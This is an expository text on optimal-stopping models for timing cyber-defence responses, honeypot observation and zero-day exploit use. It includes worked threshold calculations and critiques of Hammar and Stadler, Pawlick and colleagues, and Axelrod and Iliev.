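**The value is convex.** Take any complete plan for the future, such as "block the gateway after the next reading above seven alerts". It has one expected reward if an intrusion is under way and another if there is none. At belief b, its expected reward is b times the first plus (1 − b) times the second, which is a straight line in b. V is the expected reward of the best plan at each belief, so it is the upper edge of all these lines. It is therefore convex, meaning it never rises above the straight line between two of its points.

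**The stopping region is an interval.** Stopping at once is one of the plans, so its value is also a straight line, which is 200b − 100 in the 2021 model. V is never below this line, and stopping is optimal exactly where V equals the line.

Suppose that stopping is optimal at beliefs of 0.4 and 0.8. V then equals the stopping line at both points. V is convex, so it cannot rise above the line between them, and it cannot fall below the line anywhere. V therefore equals the line all the way from 0.4 to 0.8, so stopping is also optimal at 0.6.

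**The interval includes 1.** At a belief of 1, no alert can change the defender's belief. Stopping later earns the same 100 as stopping now but loses 90 for every step of waiting, so the defender should stop at once.

An interval that includes 1 has to run from some level b* up to 1, and b* is the threshold. Unlike the lowest roll worth keeping in the die game, the threshold is the same at every step, because p is constant and the problem has no fixed last step.

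The proof needs no assumptions about the alerts, not even that high counts indicate an intrusion. Hammar and Stadler need such an assumption only when the defender has several responses. The proof does require the reward for stopping to be linear in the belief. *POMDP Structural Results for Controlled Sensing* (2017) notes that the stopping region may no longer be convex if the false-alarm penalty is nonlinear. When the belief is a single probability, this means the region can split into separate pieces.

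The last step of the argument also requires that an intruder do more harm per time step than the service provides in benefit, an assumption that Hammar makes explicit. If the harm were smaller than the benefit, the defender would gain by leaving the gateway open even when certain of an intrusion.

### How high is the threshold?

The theorem does not give the value of b*, but two simple comparisons narrow it down. Take the 2022 rewards with a single response.

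The first comparison is between stopping now and stopping one step later, whatever the next alerts show. Stopping now earns 12.5b on average. Stopping one step later earns 1 − 10b for the extra step and then 12.5 times the probability that an intrusion is under way by then:

1 − 10b + 12.5 × (b + 0.01(1 − b)).

The later stop is better whenever the defender's belief b is below 1/9, so the defender should wait at every such belief. The threshold b* is therefore at least 1/9, or about 0.11.

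For the second comparison, suppose the defender will know from the next step onward whether an intruder is inside. The only loss from waiting is then one step of delay if an intruder is already inside, which gives an expected loss of 9b. Without that knowledge, the expected loss from waiting is at least as large. Stopping now has an expected loss of 112.5(1 − b), which is no more than 9b once b reaches 25/27. The defender should therefore stop at any belief of 25/27 or higher, so b* is at most about 0.93.

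With general costs, the lower limit is pF/(C + pF) and the upper limit is F/(C + F). The table gives these limits for both of Hammar and Stadler's models and for an example from Hammar's thesis. In that example, the defender gains 1 per step of service, loses 1.1 to an intrusion, and gains 1 for stopping a real intrusion.

| Model | p | Cost per step of delay | Cost of a false alarm | Threshold is at least | Threshold is at most |
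|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hammar and Stadler, 2021 | 0.2 | 90 | 250 | 0.357 | 0.735 |
| Hammar and Stadler, 2022, one response | 0.01 | 9 | 112.5 | 0.111 | 0.926 |
| Hammar's example | 0.01 | 0.1 | 101 | 0.910 | 0.999 |

In Hammar's example, the harm from an intruder barely exceeds the value of the service, so the defender should wait until it is nearly certain of an intrusion before blocking the gateway. At a belief of 0.93, whether it should block depends on the alerts, while the defender with the 2022 rewards should always block.

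### What better alerts change

Between the two limits, the threshold depends on how much the defender can expect to learn by waiting. A defender with detailed alerts could always ignore the detail and act like a defender with cruder ones. More detailed alerts therefore never make waiting less valuable, so they never lower the threshold.

In the extreme case where alerts carry no information, the defender's belief that an intrusion has started only rises with time, so once stopping now is better than stopping one step later, it stays better. The threshold is then at its lower limit, 1/9. A defender who starts with a clean network reaches it after 12 steps, or six minutes, and closes the gateway even though the chance of an intrusion is only 11 per cent.

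No real operator would run a service this way. The policy follows from the model's assumption that the defender can never reopen the gateway after blocking it. The only loss from a false alarm is therefore the service that the gateway would have provided until the next intrusion. An operator who could close the gateway for ten minutes, check the servers and reopen it would face a different problem.

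Between the extremes, the question has an exact answer if harmless activity never triggers an alert and an intrusion triggers one with probability q in each step. The first alert then proves that an intruder is inside. A defender could wait for that alert, however long it takes.

- If an intrusion is already under way, the alert takes 1/q steps on average, at a cost of 9/q.
- If there is no intrusion yet, the delay counts only from its start. The first step of the intrusion may already trigger the alert, so the average delay is one step shorter and the cost is 9/q − 9.

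Averaging the two gives 9/q − 9(1 − b). Stopping now costs 112.5(1 − b). The two are equal at

b* = 1 − 2/(27q).

This formula holds when q is at least 1/12. With weaker alerts, a quiet step no longer lowers a belief of 1/9, and the threshold stays at the lower limit.

| Chance of an alert per step of intrusion | Threshold |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.926 |
| 0.5 | 0.852 |
| 0.2 | 0.630 |
| 0.1 | 0.259 |
| 1/12 or less | 0.111 |

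Suppose a tip-off puts the belief at 0.8. With q = 0.5, the defender should wait, because one quiet step would lower the belief to 0.67 and a second to 0.51. With q = 0.2, quiet steps lower the belief much less, and the defender should block the gateway immediately. Without a tip-off, the belief of a defender with q = 0.5 stays at about 0.01, far below the threshold, until an alert arrives.

Value iteration converges to the same threshold. For q = 0.5, the threshold is 0.111 if the defender can wait only one step, as in the first comparison above. It rises to 0.140 if the defender can wait up to two steps, 0.359 with ten and 0.785 with 100, and it approaches 0.852 as the limit increases further. The rise is slow because much of the benefit of waiting comes from the service that continues until the next intrusion, which is 100 steps away on average.

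Hammar and Stadler also solved a small example by value iteration in 2021. The number of alerts is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 4 without an intrusion, and anything from 0 to 5 during one. They found a threshold of about 0.357, which is 5/14, the lower limit for their rewards. The alerts are too weak to raise the threshold above that limit. A reading of 5 proves an intrusion, but any other reading has a likelihood ratio of 5/6, which lowers the belief only slightly. The chance of an intrusion starting at each step, p = 0.2, raises the belief by more. From 5/14, even a reading below 5 leaves the belief at 0.44, so once the belief reaches the threshold, no later reading can bring it back below.

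### Thresholds learned in simulation

In their main 2021 experiment, Hammar and Stadler assumed that the defender did not know the alert distributions and so could not calculate the belief. They instead trained a neural network by reinforcement learning, which improves a policy through trial and error, in a simulation based on 11,000 steps of measurements. Its inputs were the time and the total numbers of severe alerts, warnings and login attempts so far. They trained one policy against a noisy attacker who used port scans and another against a stealthier attacker who used pings.

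Following about six hours of training, the policies stopped after six steps on average against the noisy attacker and five against the stealthy one. The stealthy attacker also caused more false alarms. Both policies behaved much like threshold rules, becoming very likely to stop once the total of severe alerts and warnings passed 130.

This agrees with the theorem only loosely, because a belief falls after a quiet step and a total does not. Ordinary traffic would therefore eventually push the total past 130. The experiment hardly tests this weakness, since with p = 0.2 an intrusion usually starts within a few steps. Hammar and Stadler judged the policies close to optimal by comparing them with a defender who knows when the intrusion starts, but did not calculate the best policy for a defender who sees only alerts.

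### When watching an intruder is worthwhile

Some defenders may let a known intruder stay in a *honeypot*, a decoy machine that records what an attacker does, and use the recordings to improve their defences. In *Optimal Timing in Dynamic and Robust Attacker Engagement During Advanced Persistent Threats*, Pawlick, Nguyen and colleagues (2017) asked how long such a defender should watch before ejecting the intruder.

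In this model, the defender knows that the attacker is inside and sees which machine the attacker is on. The defender's probability of an intrusion is therefore always 1, and a defender who acted once it passed a threshold would eject the attacker immediately. The attacker moves from machine to machine, staying on each for a time T, and cannot tell decoys from normal machines. A fraction r of the machines are normal.

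While the attacker is on a decoy, the defender gains information worth v per hour and pays h per hour to run the decoy. On a normal machine, the attacker does damage worth d per hour. The information still to be gained, U, starts at U₀ and falls as the defender learns. U and the type of machine together replace the belief.

The optimal policy depends on where the attacker is:

- On a decoy, the defender lets the attacker stay until there is nothing left to learn.
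- On a normal machine, the defender ejects the attacker at once if U is below a threshold ω, and otherwise waits for the attacker to move.

Ejecting the attacker partway through a stay on a normal machine is never optimal, because the defender would suffer damage without the chance to learn more.

The threshold balances the damage before the next decoy against the information to be gained there. An attacker on a normal machine spends T/(1 − r) hours on such machines, on average, before reaching a decoy. If one stay on a decoy is long enough to learn everything that remains, the net gain there is U(v − h)/v. Setting this equal to the expected damage gives

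ω = vTd / [(v − h)(1 − r)].

Pawlick and colleagues derive a longer formula for cases where the defender needs several stays. If the damage is so high that dT/(1 − r) always exceeds the defender's expected gain, the defender should eject the attacker from every normal machine immediately.

The simulations used a network of 16 normal machines and 4 decoys, so r = 0.8. Suppose the attacker stays two hours on each machine, the defender gains 10 units of information per hour while the attacker is on a decoy, at no running cost, and the attacker does 1 unit of damage per hour on a normal machine. The attacker then spends ten hours on normal machines before reaching a decoy and does 10 units of damage. The defender should tolerate this only if at least 10 units of information remain to be learned. If the damage were 2.5 units per hour or more, no amount of remaining information would justify waiting.

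The threshold rises with the damage rate and with the share of normal machines. Pawlick and colleagues comment that it falls as the share of normal machines rises, but under their formula, more normal machines mean more damage before the next decoy.

In three of five simulated attacks under this policy, the defender ejected the attacker near the moment of greatest total gain. In one of those three, the attacker first spent a long time on normal machines and caused heavy losses. The policy is best on average, but it cannot prevent an attacker from happening to take such a route.

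### An attacker who sets the pace

The threshold depends on T, which the attacker controls. Pawlick and colleagues therefore let the attacker choose T first, to minimize the defender's gain. The defender knows T and responds with the best policy for it.

An attacker who moves very quickly divides the time between decoys and normal machines in proportion to their numbers. In the example, with U₀ = 100, the defender needs ten hours of observation on decoys to learn everything. The attacker spends four times as long on normal machines and does 40 units of damage, which leaves the defender a gain of 60. In general, this gain is

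U₀ × [1 − (h + dr/(1 − r))/v].

An attacker who stays 20 hours or more on each machine is too costly to tolerate on a normal one, even when the defender has everything still to learn. The defender ejects this attacker immediately unless the first machine is a decoy, which happens with probability 0.2. In that case the defender learns everything, so the average gain is only 20. The general formula is

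U₀ × (1 − r)(v − h)/v.

The slow pace is therefore worse for the defender in this example. The two paces would be equally bad at a damage rate of 2 units per hour. At 2.25 units per hour, the fast attacker would leave the defender a gain of only 10, so the fast pace would be worse.

Pawlick and colleagues take the smaller of the two gains as the defender's approximate worst case. It is approximate because the gain rises and falls as T changes, and they did not rule out a smaller gain at some intermediate pace. They also assume that the attacker keeps the same pace for the whole attack, so the result does not cover an attacker who moves quickly through machines that look like decoys and spends longer on the rest.

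## How should several responses be spread over an intrusion, and can their thresholds be learned?

Blocking the gateway cuts off all traffic and is the most drastic response a defender has. The defender can try something milder first, such as cancelling stolen credentials, and block the gateway only if that fails. The defender then has to choose several moments to act instead of one, a problem mathematicians call *multiple stopping*.

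### Three responses in a fixed order

In their 2022 paper, Hammar and Stadler gave the defender three responses, always in the same order:

1. Revoke all user certificates, which recovers the accounts that the attacker has compromised.
2. Blacklist addresses, by adding a firewall rule that drops traffic from every address the IDS has flagged.
3. Block all incoming traffic at the gateway.

The defender can use one response per step. Some attackers lose their access after the first response, others only after the second or third. L is the number of responses needed, and l is the number left. The episode ends when the defender uses the last response.

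With three responses (L = 3), each step of waiting gives a reward of 1 for the service, minus 10/3 if an intruder is inside. A response gives no reward if there is no intrusion. During an intrusion, the first response gives 4.17, the second 6.25 and the last 12.5. Hammar later simplified this in his thesis by giving all three the same reward, 16.67.

The first two responses do not hinder the attacker in this model. The intrusion continues, with the same alerts and the same loss per step, until the last response ends it. Each response changes only the number of responses left, so the belief update does not change. *Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes. Problem Sets and Internet Supplement* (2016) notes that this makes multiple stopping simpler than a general POMDP. But the model understates the value of an early response such as revoking certificates, which in practice locks an attacker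 out of accounts.

The model's treatment of lost service is also crude. An early response takes away one step of service, whether it revokes certificates or blacklists addresses. The last response ends the service permanently, even when revoking certificates would be enough to stop the attacker.

### The value of keeping a response

Write V_l(b) for the value of the situation at belief b with l responses left, and b′ for the belief at the next step. The Bellman equation becomes

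V_l(b) = max( reward for responding + expected V_{l−1}(b′), reward for waiting + expected V_l(b′) ).

With more than one response left, the belief changes in the same way whether the defender responds or waits. The defender should therefore respond when

reward for responding − reward for waiting ≥ expected value of [ V_l(b′) − V_{l−1}(b′) ].

The left side is the immediate gain from responding, and the right side is the value of having one more response available later. If each additional response is worth less than the one before, the right side shrinks as l grows, so a defender with many responses left should be quicker to use one.

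Krishnamurthy, Aprem and Bhatt (2017), in *Multiple Stopping Time POMDPs*, calculated the value of each additional stop for an example with up to five stops. With the value of one stop scaled to 1, a second adds 0.66, a third 0.45, a fourth 0.34 and a fifth 0.29.

The main theorem of Hammar and Stadler has three parts:

- **Nested stopping regions.** If responding is optimal at some belief with l − 1 responses left, it is also optimal at that belief with l left.
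- **A single threshold when L = 1.** This is the result from their 2021 paper.
- **Falling thresholds.** If the alerts satisfy a condition called TP2, there are thresholds t₁ ≥ t₂ ≥ … ≥ t_L, and the defender should respond with l responses left exactly when the belief is at least t_l.

The first part goes back to Nakai's *The Problem of Optimal Stopping in a Partially Observable Markov Chain* (1985), which covers problems with a fixed last step. Krishnamurthy and colleagues extended it to problems without a fixed last step and added the thresholds. Both proofs assume that waiting earns nothing, so Hammar and Stadler wrote their own proof for a defender who gains or loses something at every step.

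The proof of nesting is by induction on the rounds of value iteration. It compares three defenders who have the same belief but l, l − 1 and l − 2 responses left. All values start at zero, so an extra response is worth nothing at first. The proof then shows that if extra responses have diminishing value after one round, they still do after the next.

Either all three defenders respond, or none, or only the one with the most responses, or only the two with the most. If all three do the same, the comparison reduces to the one from the previous round, averaged over the next observation. If they differ, the inequality that made the middle defender respond or wait is the one the proof needs.

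### Three thresholds worked out

Suppose again that harmless activity never triggers an alert and that an intrusion triggers one with probability 0.5 in each step. After the first alert, the defender should use its remaining responses in successive steps. The thresholds matter when a tip-off raises the defender's belief that an intrusion is under way before any alert.

Using any response except the last is a bet on a single step. If an intruder is inside, responding now saves one step of intrusion, worth 10/3 − 1 = 7/3. If not, the defender loses a step of service, worth 1, and the reward R that the response would have earned later. After a quiet step the belief is below the threshold, so the defender waits for an alert whichever choice it made. The two choices are therefore equally good at

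b = (R + 1)/(R + 1 + 7/3).

The last response has higher stakes. A mistake costs R plus 100 steps of service on average, while a correct decision avoids the whole wait for an alert. The same comparison as for a single response gives a threshold of

b = 1 − (7/3)/[ 0.5 × (R + 100 + 7/3) ].

| Responses left | R in the 2022 paper | Threshold | R in Hammar's thesis | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
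| 3 | 4.17 | 0.69 | 16.67 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 6.25 | 0.76 | 16.67 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 12.5 | 0.96 | 16.67 | 0.96 |

Under the 2022 rewards, if a tip-off puts the belief at 0.8, the defender revokes the certificates at once, because 0.8 is above the 0.69 threshold for that response. If the next step is quiet, the belief falls to 0.67, which is below the 0.76 threshold for blacklisting, so the defender does not blacklist any addresses yet. When an alert comes, it blacklists the flagged addresses, and one step later it blocks the gateway.

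With the rewards from the thesis, the first two thresholds are equal. *Monotone Multiple Stopping and Last-Success Problems* (2026), which concerns stopping on the last success in a series of trials, also describes cases where thresholds are equal. The decision maker still uses the stops at different times.

### When the order reverses

The thresholds are not always lower when more responses remain. One example uses the rewards from the thesis, but an intrusion triggers an alert in only one step out of ten, and the belief is 0.81.

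With one response left, blocking the gateway earns 0.81 × 16.67 = 13.5 on average. The alternative is to wait for an alert. If an intruder is already inside, the defender then loses 7/3 per step for an average of ten steps before earning 16.67, for a total of −6.7. If no intruder is inside yet, the defender earns 100 from the service, loses 21 during the undetected part of the later intrusion and earns 16.67, for a total of 95.7. Waiting therefore earns 12.8 on average, which is less than 13.5, so the defender should block the gateway.

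With two responses left, the defender earns 28.0 on average by using one now and then waiting for an alert, and 29.4 by waiting for an alert before using either, so the defender should wait. The thresholds are 0.80 with one response left and 0.83 with two, which contradicts the first and third parts of the theorem.

The order reverses because only the last response ends the intrusion. When alerts are rare, an intruder can stay a long time, and the last response prevents all of that damage, while an earlier response prevents only one step of it. With these rewards, the reversal occurs once an intrusion triggers an alert in fewer than about one in six steps.

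The gap is in the proof's comparison of defenders with two, one and no responses left. It gives the defender with none left the reward for waiting, but in the model that defender's episode is over and it earns nothing. The problem does not arise for Krishnamurthy and colleagues, because waiting earns nothing in their version. If the first two responses slowed the attacker down, as they would in a real network, they would have some of the last response's advantage.

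### What TP2 adds

Nested stopping regions need not have thresholds. In the slides for a 2022 talk, Hammar and Stadler draw a case that nesting alone would allow. The stopping region with two responses left contains the region with one left, plus an interval at lower beliefs, with a gap between the two.

The proof for a single response relied on the value of stopping being a straight line to rule out gaps. With more responses left, the value of stopping includes V_{l−1} and is curved, which Krishnamurthy and colleagues identify as the main difficulty of multiple stopping. The comparison is now between two convex functions, and their difference may not be convex.

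The proof for several responses instead shows that the advantage of responding grows with the belief. It orders the observations from the most reassuring to the most alarming. It then requires that a defender with a higher belief expects more alarming observations, and that a more alarming observation leads to a higher belief. *Total positivity of order 2* (TP2) guarantees both. The following probabilities satisfy it.

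| | Few alerts | Many alerts |
|---|---|---|
| No intrusion | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Intrusion | 0.3 | 0.7 |

The table is TP2 because the product of its main diagonal minus the product of the other diagonal is not negative: 0.8 × 0.7 − 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.50. Equivalently, the likelihood ratio rises from left to right, here from 0.375 to 3.5. In a larger table, the test must hold for every choice of two rows and two columns.

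An attacker who disables a sensor could produce a table that fails.

| | Few alerts | Many alerts |
|---|---|---|
| No intrusion | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Intrusion | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Here the result is 0.6 × 0.1 − 0.4 × 0.9 = −0.30, and the likelihood ratio falls from 1.5 to 0.25.

TP2 requires more than an upward shift in the counts during an intrusion, although Hammar and Stadler suggest that such a shift is enough. Suppose low, medium and high counts have probabilities 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4 without an intrusion, and 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5 during one. The intrusion shifts the counts upward, but the likelihood ratios are 0.6, 2 and 1.25. A medium count is therefore stronger evidence of an intrusion than a high one, which violates TP2.

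In a model with only two hidden states, a failure of TP2 is easy to repair by listing the observations in order of their likelihood ratios, because the belief depends on an observation's ratio and not on its label. Swapping the columns of the sensor example changes the result from −0.30 to 0.30. Hammar has to number the observations anyway, because combinations of severe alerts, warnings and login attempts have no natural order. TP2 therefore doesn't really restrict a defender who acts on the belief, but it matters to one who sets a threshold directly on the alert count.

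TP2 also matters when the hidden state has more than two values, such as the stages of an attack, because one order may not suit every pair of stages. With three states, the belief is a point in a triangle and the threshold becomes a curve. *Structural Results for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes* (2015) gives conditions under which this curve crosses any line from one corner to the opposite side only once.

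The rewards must also fit the order of the states. Krishnamurthy and colleagues give an example with three states and two stops, in which the first stop earns the largest reward in one state and the second earns the largest in another. The stopping regions are then not nested, and the policy no longer has a threshold form. A defender could face the same problem if blacklisting addresses worked best during a scan and revoking certificates worked best after the attacker had guessed a password.

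### Learning the thresholds by simulation

In the 2022 experiment, the counts in one step could take more than 18 million combinations of values, which made exact calculation impractical. Because of the theorem, the defender needs to find only L numbers instead of a decision for every belief. Hammar and Stadler searched for these numbers with threshold simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (T-SPSA).

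The algorithm first replaces each sharp threshold with a smooth one, so that a small change in the threshold causes a small change in the expected reward. Let x be the odds of an intrusion at the current belief divided by the odds at the threshold. The defender responds with probability

x²⁰/(1 + x²⁰).

With a threshold of 0.5, the defender responds 2 per cent of the time at a belief of 0.45, half the time at 0.5 and 98 per cent of the time at 0.55.

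Each threshold corresponds to a number θ that can take any value, with threshold = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). This keeps the threshold between 0 and 1 whatever the algorithm does to θ. Each round then has four steps:

1. Draw +1 or −1 at random for each threshold.
2. Simulate one episode with every θ moved by an amount c in its drawn direction, and another with every θ moved by c in the opposite direction.
3. Subtract the second episode's reward from the first and divide by 2c. Multiplying the result by each threshold's +1 or −1 gives an estimate of the gradient, the direction in which the reward rises fastest.
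4. Move each θ by a step size a times its estimate.

Suppose all three thresholds start at 0.5, so every θ is 0. The algorithm draws +1, −1 and +1, with c = 1. The first episode uses thresholds of 0.73, 0.27 and 0.73, and the second uses 0.27, 0.73 and 0.27. If the rewards are 90 and 70, the gradient estimate is 10, −10 and 10. With a step size of 0.062, the thresholds become 0.65, 0.35 and 0.65.

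One such estimate is very unreliable, because the difference of 20 may come from only one of the three thresholds, or from an intrusion that happened to start later in the first episode. Over thousands of rounds with new random directions, these errors tend to cancel out. Each round needs only two episodes however many thresholds there are, whereas testing the thresholds one at a time would take two episodes per threshold.

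Both c and a shrink as training goes on. In round n, the 2022 paper uses c = 1/n^0.101 and a = 1/(n + 100)^0.602. Hammar's thesis has the two exponents swapped, which would violate its own conditions for convergence.

Under those conditions, the algorithm is certain to converge, but only to a local optimum, a set of thresholds that no small change improves. A very different set could be better, so Hammar and Stadler ran the algorithm several times from different starting points.

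Krishnamurthy and colleagues had already used the same gradient method to learn thresholds for multiple stopping. Their version forces the thresholds into the order their theorem predicts, while T-SPSA allows any order, which is useful when the order reverses.

### The replica network

The algorithm needs the distributions of alerts and login attempts with and without an intrusion to simulate an episode. Hammar and Stadler measured them in an emulation with 31 components, including the gateway and application servers. The external links had limited bandwidth and lost some packets at random. Three containers acted as clients, and the intrusion detection system Snort ran on the gateway.

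The 21,000 steps of measurements cover both normal operation and intrusions by three scripted attackers.

| Attacker | Search for targets | Method of entry | Responses needed | Length of script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | Port scan | Mostly password guessing | 1 | 14 steps |
| Experienced | Ping scan | Password guessing and software flaws | 2 | 19 steps |
| Expert | Ping scan | Software flaws only | 3 | 16 steps |

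The simulator draws alert counts at random from the measured distributions, and an episode takes milliseconds. In the emulation, the attacker and the defender execute real commands, the defender reads real log files, and an episode takes minutes. If the attacker reaches the end of the script before the defender takes the last response, the attacker starts the script again.

Hammar and Stadler trained a separate policy against each attacker for 10,000 simulated episodes and repeated the training five times with different random seeds. One training run took about four hours on a graphics processor, plus about 12 hours for tests in the emulation. Each policy evaluation used 500 simulated episodes but only 5 emulated ones.

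### How well the learned thresholds performed

Hammar and Stadler report that the learned policies prevented intrusions with a probability "close to 1" and used up their responses before an intrusion began with a probability "close to 0". They show the detailed results only in plots. The average reward was close to that of an ideal defender who knows when the intrusion starts, so the learned policies cannot have been far from optimal in the simulator.

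The policies did best against the novice, who triggers the most alerts. Against the other two attackers, they were more likely to respond too early. They did slightly worse in the emulation than in the simulator against all three attackers.

Two simple policies did much worse. One responded whenever there was an alert, and the other used Snort's own rules for dropping traffic. Snort has no equivalent of the three responses, so Hammar and Stadler counted every 100 dropped packets as one response, and Snort's score depends heavily on that choice.

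They also compared T-SPSA with three other algorithms in the simulator:

- **Proximal policy optimization (PPO)** is a general reinforcement learning method that trains a neural network. Both PPO and T-SPSA came close to an optimal policy within an hour, but T-SPSA was considerably faster because it had only a few thresholds to adjust.
- **Heuristic search value iteration (HSVI)** is a refined form of value iteration for POMDPs. It did not converge in the time allowed.
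- **Shiryaev's rule** uses a single threshold, which they set to 0.75 after a search. It earned less than T-SPSA.

Hammar and Stadler attribute T-SPSA's advantage over Shiryaev's rule to having several thresholds. Several thresholds cannot explain any advantage against the novice, because a single response needs only one. T-SPSA also adjusted its thresholds to each attacker, while they report only one threshold, 0.75, for Shiryaev's rule. A fairer test would have given Shiryaev's rule the best single threshold for each attacker.

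Krishnamurthy and colleagues provide better evidence for planning the stops together. They used data from the video service Periscope to time five advertisements during a live broadcast. Their thresholds earned 10 per cent more than a policy that treated each advertisement as a new single-stop problem, and 25 per cent more than showing them at regular intervals. But viewers' interest rises and falls many times during a broadcast, whereas an intrusion in Hammar and Stadler's model starts once and continues until the last response.

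### How far the emulation supports the result

Five emulated episodes are too few to estimate precisely how often a policy fails. A policy that fails 20 per cent of the time would still succeed in all five episodes about a third of the time. Pooling the five training runs gives 25 episodes per attacker. Even if the defender had succeeded in all 25, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 11 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level.

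The emulation tests the policies under conditions that the simulator leaves out. The simulator draws the counts in each step independently, while counts in a running network can depend on what happened in earlier steps. Commands in a running network also take time and have side effects. Any of these differences could have made the policies fail, but the results were similar in both systems, which suggests that the differences did little harm here.

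The test was still easy in other ways. The training data and the test episodes came from the same replica, with the same kind of client traffic, the same attack scripts and the same chance of an intrusion starting in each step. Each policy was tested only against the attacker it had trained against, and it had exactly the number of responses needed to stop that attacker. A real defender would not know in advance whether the intruder was a novice or an expert, so they would not know which alert distributions to use in the belief update or how many responses to plan for.

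Hammar and Stadler acknowledge two further limits. First, the defender learns when to respond but not which response to choose, so it must revoke certificates first even if blocking an address would work better. Second, the attackers start at random times and follow their scripts whatever the defender does. None of them waits for a busy hour, pauses after losing an account or gives up when the risk of detection becomes too high.

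## When should an attacker strike, and when should it wait?

A real attacker can choose when to begin, unlike the attackers in Hammar and Stadler's models, and may hold a way into a network for months before using it. Using it may expose it, but waiting gives other people time to find and close it.

### Stealth, persistence and stakes

In *Timing of cyber conflict*, Axelrod and Iliev (2014) consider an attacker who holds a capability such as a *zero-day exploit*, a way of using a software flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. In each period, say a year, the attacker sees the *stakes*, which are how much a strike would be worth then. The attacker knows how likely various stakes are in future periods, but the current stakes do not help predict later ones.

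Three numbers describe the attacker's position:

- **Stealth, S,** is the probability that the exploit will still work next period if the attacker uses it now.
- **Persistence, P,** is the probability that it will still work next period if the attacker holds it back.
- **The discount rate, w,** is the present value of a gain of 1 in the next period.

Write V for the value of a working exploit at the start of a period, before the attacker sees the stakes. Striking at stakes s is worth s + wSV, because the attacker gains s and keeps the exploit with probability S. Waiting is worth wPV. The attacker should therefore strike when

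s ≥ w(P − S)V.

The right side is the expected loss from striking. P − S is how much striking raises the risk of losing the exploit, and wV is the value today of having a working exploit next period.

To find V, suppose the attacker strikes whenever the stakes reach some threshold T. Let q be the probability of that in any period, and G the average stakes when it happens. Then

V = q(G + wSV) + (1 − q)wPV,

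and solving for V gives

V = qG / [1 − wP + qw(P − S)].

The best threshold is the one with the highest V.

Axelrod and Iliev use the roll of a die for the stakes. In an example with persistence P = 0.8, stealth S = 0.4 and discount factor w = 0.9, an attacker who strikes on a 3 or more does so with probability q = 2/3, at average stakes of G = 4.5. The expected value V is then 3/0.52 = 5.77. A threshold of 2 gives 5.75, and the others give 5.47 or less. Striking reduces the expected future value by 0.9 × (0.8 − 0.4) × 5.77 = 2.08, so the attacker should strike on a 3 or more. A roll of 2 is a close call, since striking is worth 4.08 and waiting 4.15.

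If S is 0, the first strike destroys the exploit. The attacker is then like the house seller, who can accept only one offer.

### Why persistence favours patience and stealth favours use

Persistence (P) and stealth (S) both raise an exploit's value (V), but they have opposite effects on when to use it. Higher persistence raises both P − S and V, so the attacker gives up more by striking. Higher stealth narrows P − S but raises V, so its effect is less obvious.

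Write c for the cost of striking, w(P − S)V. The attacker can always wait, which is worth wPV, and striking adds s − c whenever the stakes exceed c. Therefore

V = wPV + E[ max(s − c, 0) ].

Solving for V and putting the result into the definition of c gives

c = [ w(P − S)/(1 − wP) ] × E[ max(s − c, 0) ].

As c rises, the left side of the equation grows and the right side shrinks, so only one value of c satisfies it. That value is larger when the factor in square brackets is larger. The factor rises with P and falls with S, so the attacker should be more patient when the exploit is more persistent or less stealthy. It also rises with w, so an attacker who cares more about the future should wait for higher stakes.

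| Persistence | Stealth | Value of the exploit | Cost of striking | Strike on a roll of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 4.27 | 0.77 | 1 or more |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 5.77 | 2.08 | 3 or more |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 7.69 | 3.46 | 4 or more |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 4.29 | 2.70 | 3 or more |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 7.75 | 1.40 | 2 or more |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 12.50 | 0 | 1 or more |

The best time to strike also depends on how the stakes are distributed. A criminal who exploits stolen credit card data earns about the same in every period, so has no reason to wait. In international conflicts, a few events matter far more than the rest. Axelrod and Iliev represent this by changing the faces of the die to 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. With P = 0.8 and S = 0.4, striking then gives up 7.3 in expected future gains, so the attacker should strike only at 8 or more. That happens in half of all periods, compared with two thirds for the ordinary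 die.

For defenders, the lesson is that a quiet period is weak evidence of safety. A capable attacker may be waiting for higher stakes.

### Four cases

Axelrod and Iliev compare the model with four events, three of which are cyber operations. The governments accused of those operations have not admitted responsibility, so the attributions are allegations.

| Case | Stealth | Persistence | Stakes | Best policy in the model | What happened |
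|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, a worm that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment | Fairly high | Low | High | Strike at once | Apparently an early strike |
| Iran's attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco | Low | Not estimated | High | Strike at once | A hasty strike |
| China's everyday cyber espionage | Moderate | Unknown | Moderate | Depends on persistence | Constant use |
| China's halt to rare-earth exports, 2010 | Low | High | Moderate | Wait | An immediate halt |

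Stuxnet disabled about 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges at the plant and escaped detection for 17 months. The attack on Saudi Aramco spread to 30,000 workstations, but the company noticed it promptly and cleaned up within four days. In the fourth case, which is not a cyberattack, China produced 97 per cent of the world's rare-earth exports and cut them off during a dispute with Japan over a detained fishing captain. Japan released him within three days, but importing countries then invested in other suppliers, so China could not use the same threat again. Axelrod and Iliev conclude that China should have waited for a more important dispute.

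The four cases are a weak test of the model. Axelrod and Iliev estimated stealth, persistence and stakes after the events instead of measuring them. To explain the espionage, they suggest that China may have expected low persistence, or high stealth against some targets. Either expectation would fit the model, but they have no independent evidence of what China expected. They attribute the one case that contradicts the model to a mistake by China. The sample also includes only attackers that acted, because an exploit that a government is still saving leaves no public trace. It therefore cannot show whether attackers wait when waiting is optimal under the model.

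Even Stuxnet's low persistence is doubtful. Axelrod and Iliev infer it from the worm's use of four zero-day exploits, any of which someone might have discovered. But they also cite a finding that other researchers independently rediscovered only 3 to 5 per cent of browser flaws over three years. At that rate, there is at least a 93 per cent chance that all four exploits would go undiscovered for a year.

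### How long does an undisclosed flaw survive?

The browser figure corresponds to a persistence of about 0.98 per year. For stealth, Axelrod and Iliev cite an average duration of 312 days for a zero-day attack. If discovery is equally likely on every day, an exploit in use has about a 0.31 probability of surviving a full year. With these values and the ordinary die, striking reduces the exploit's expected future value by about 3.6, so the attacker should wait for a roll of at least 4.

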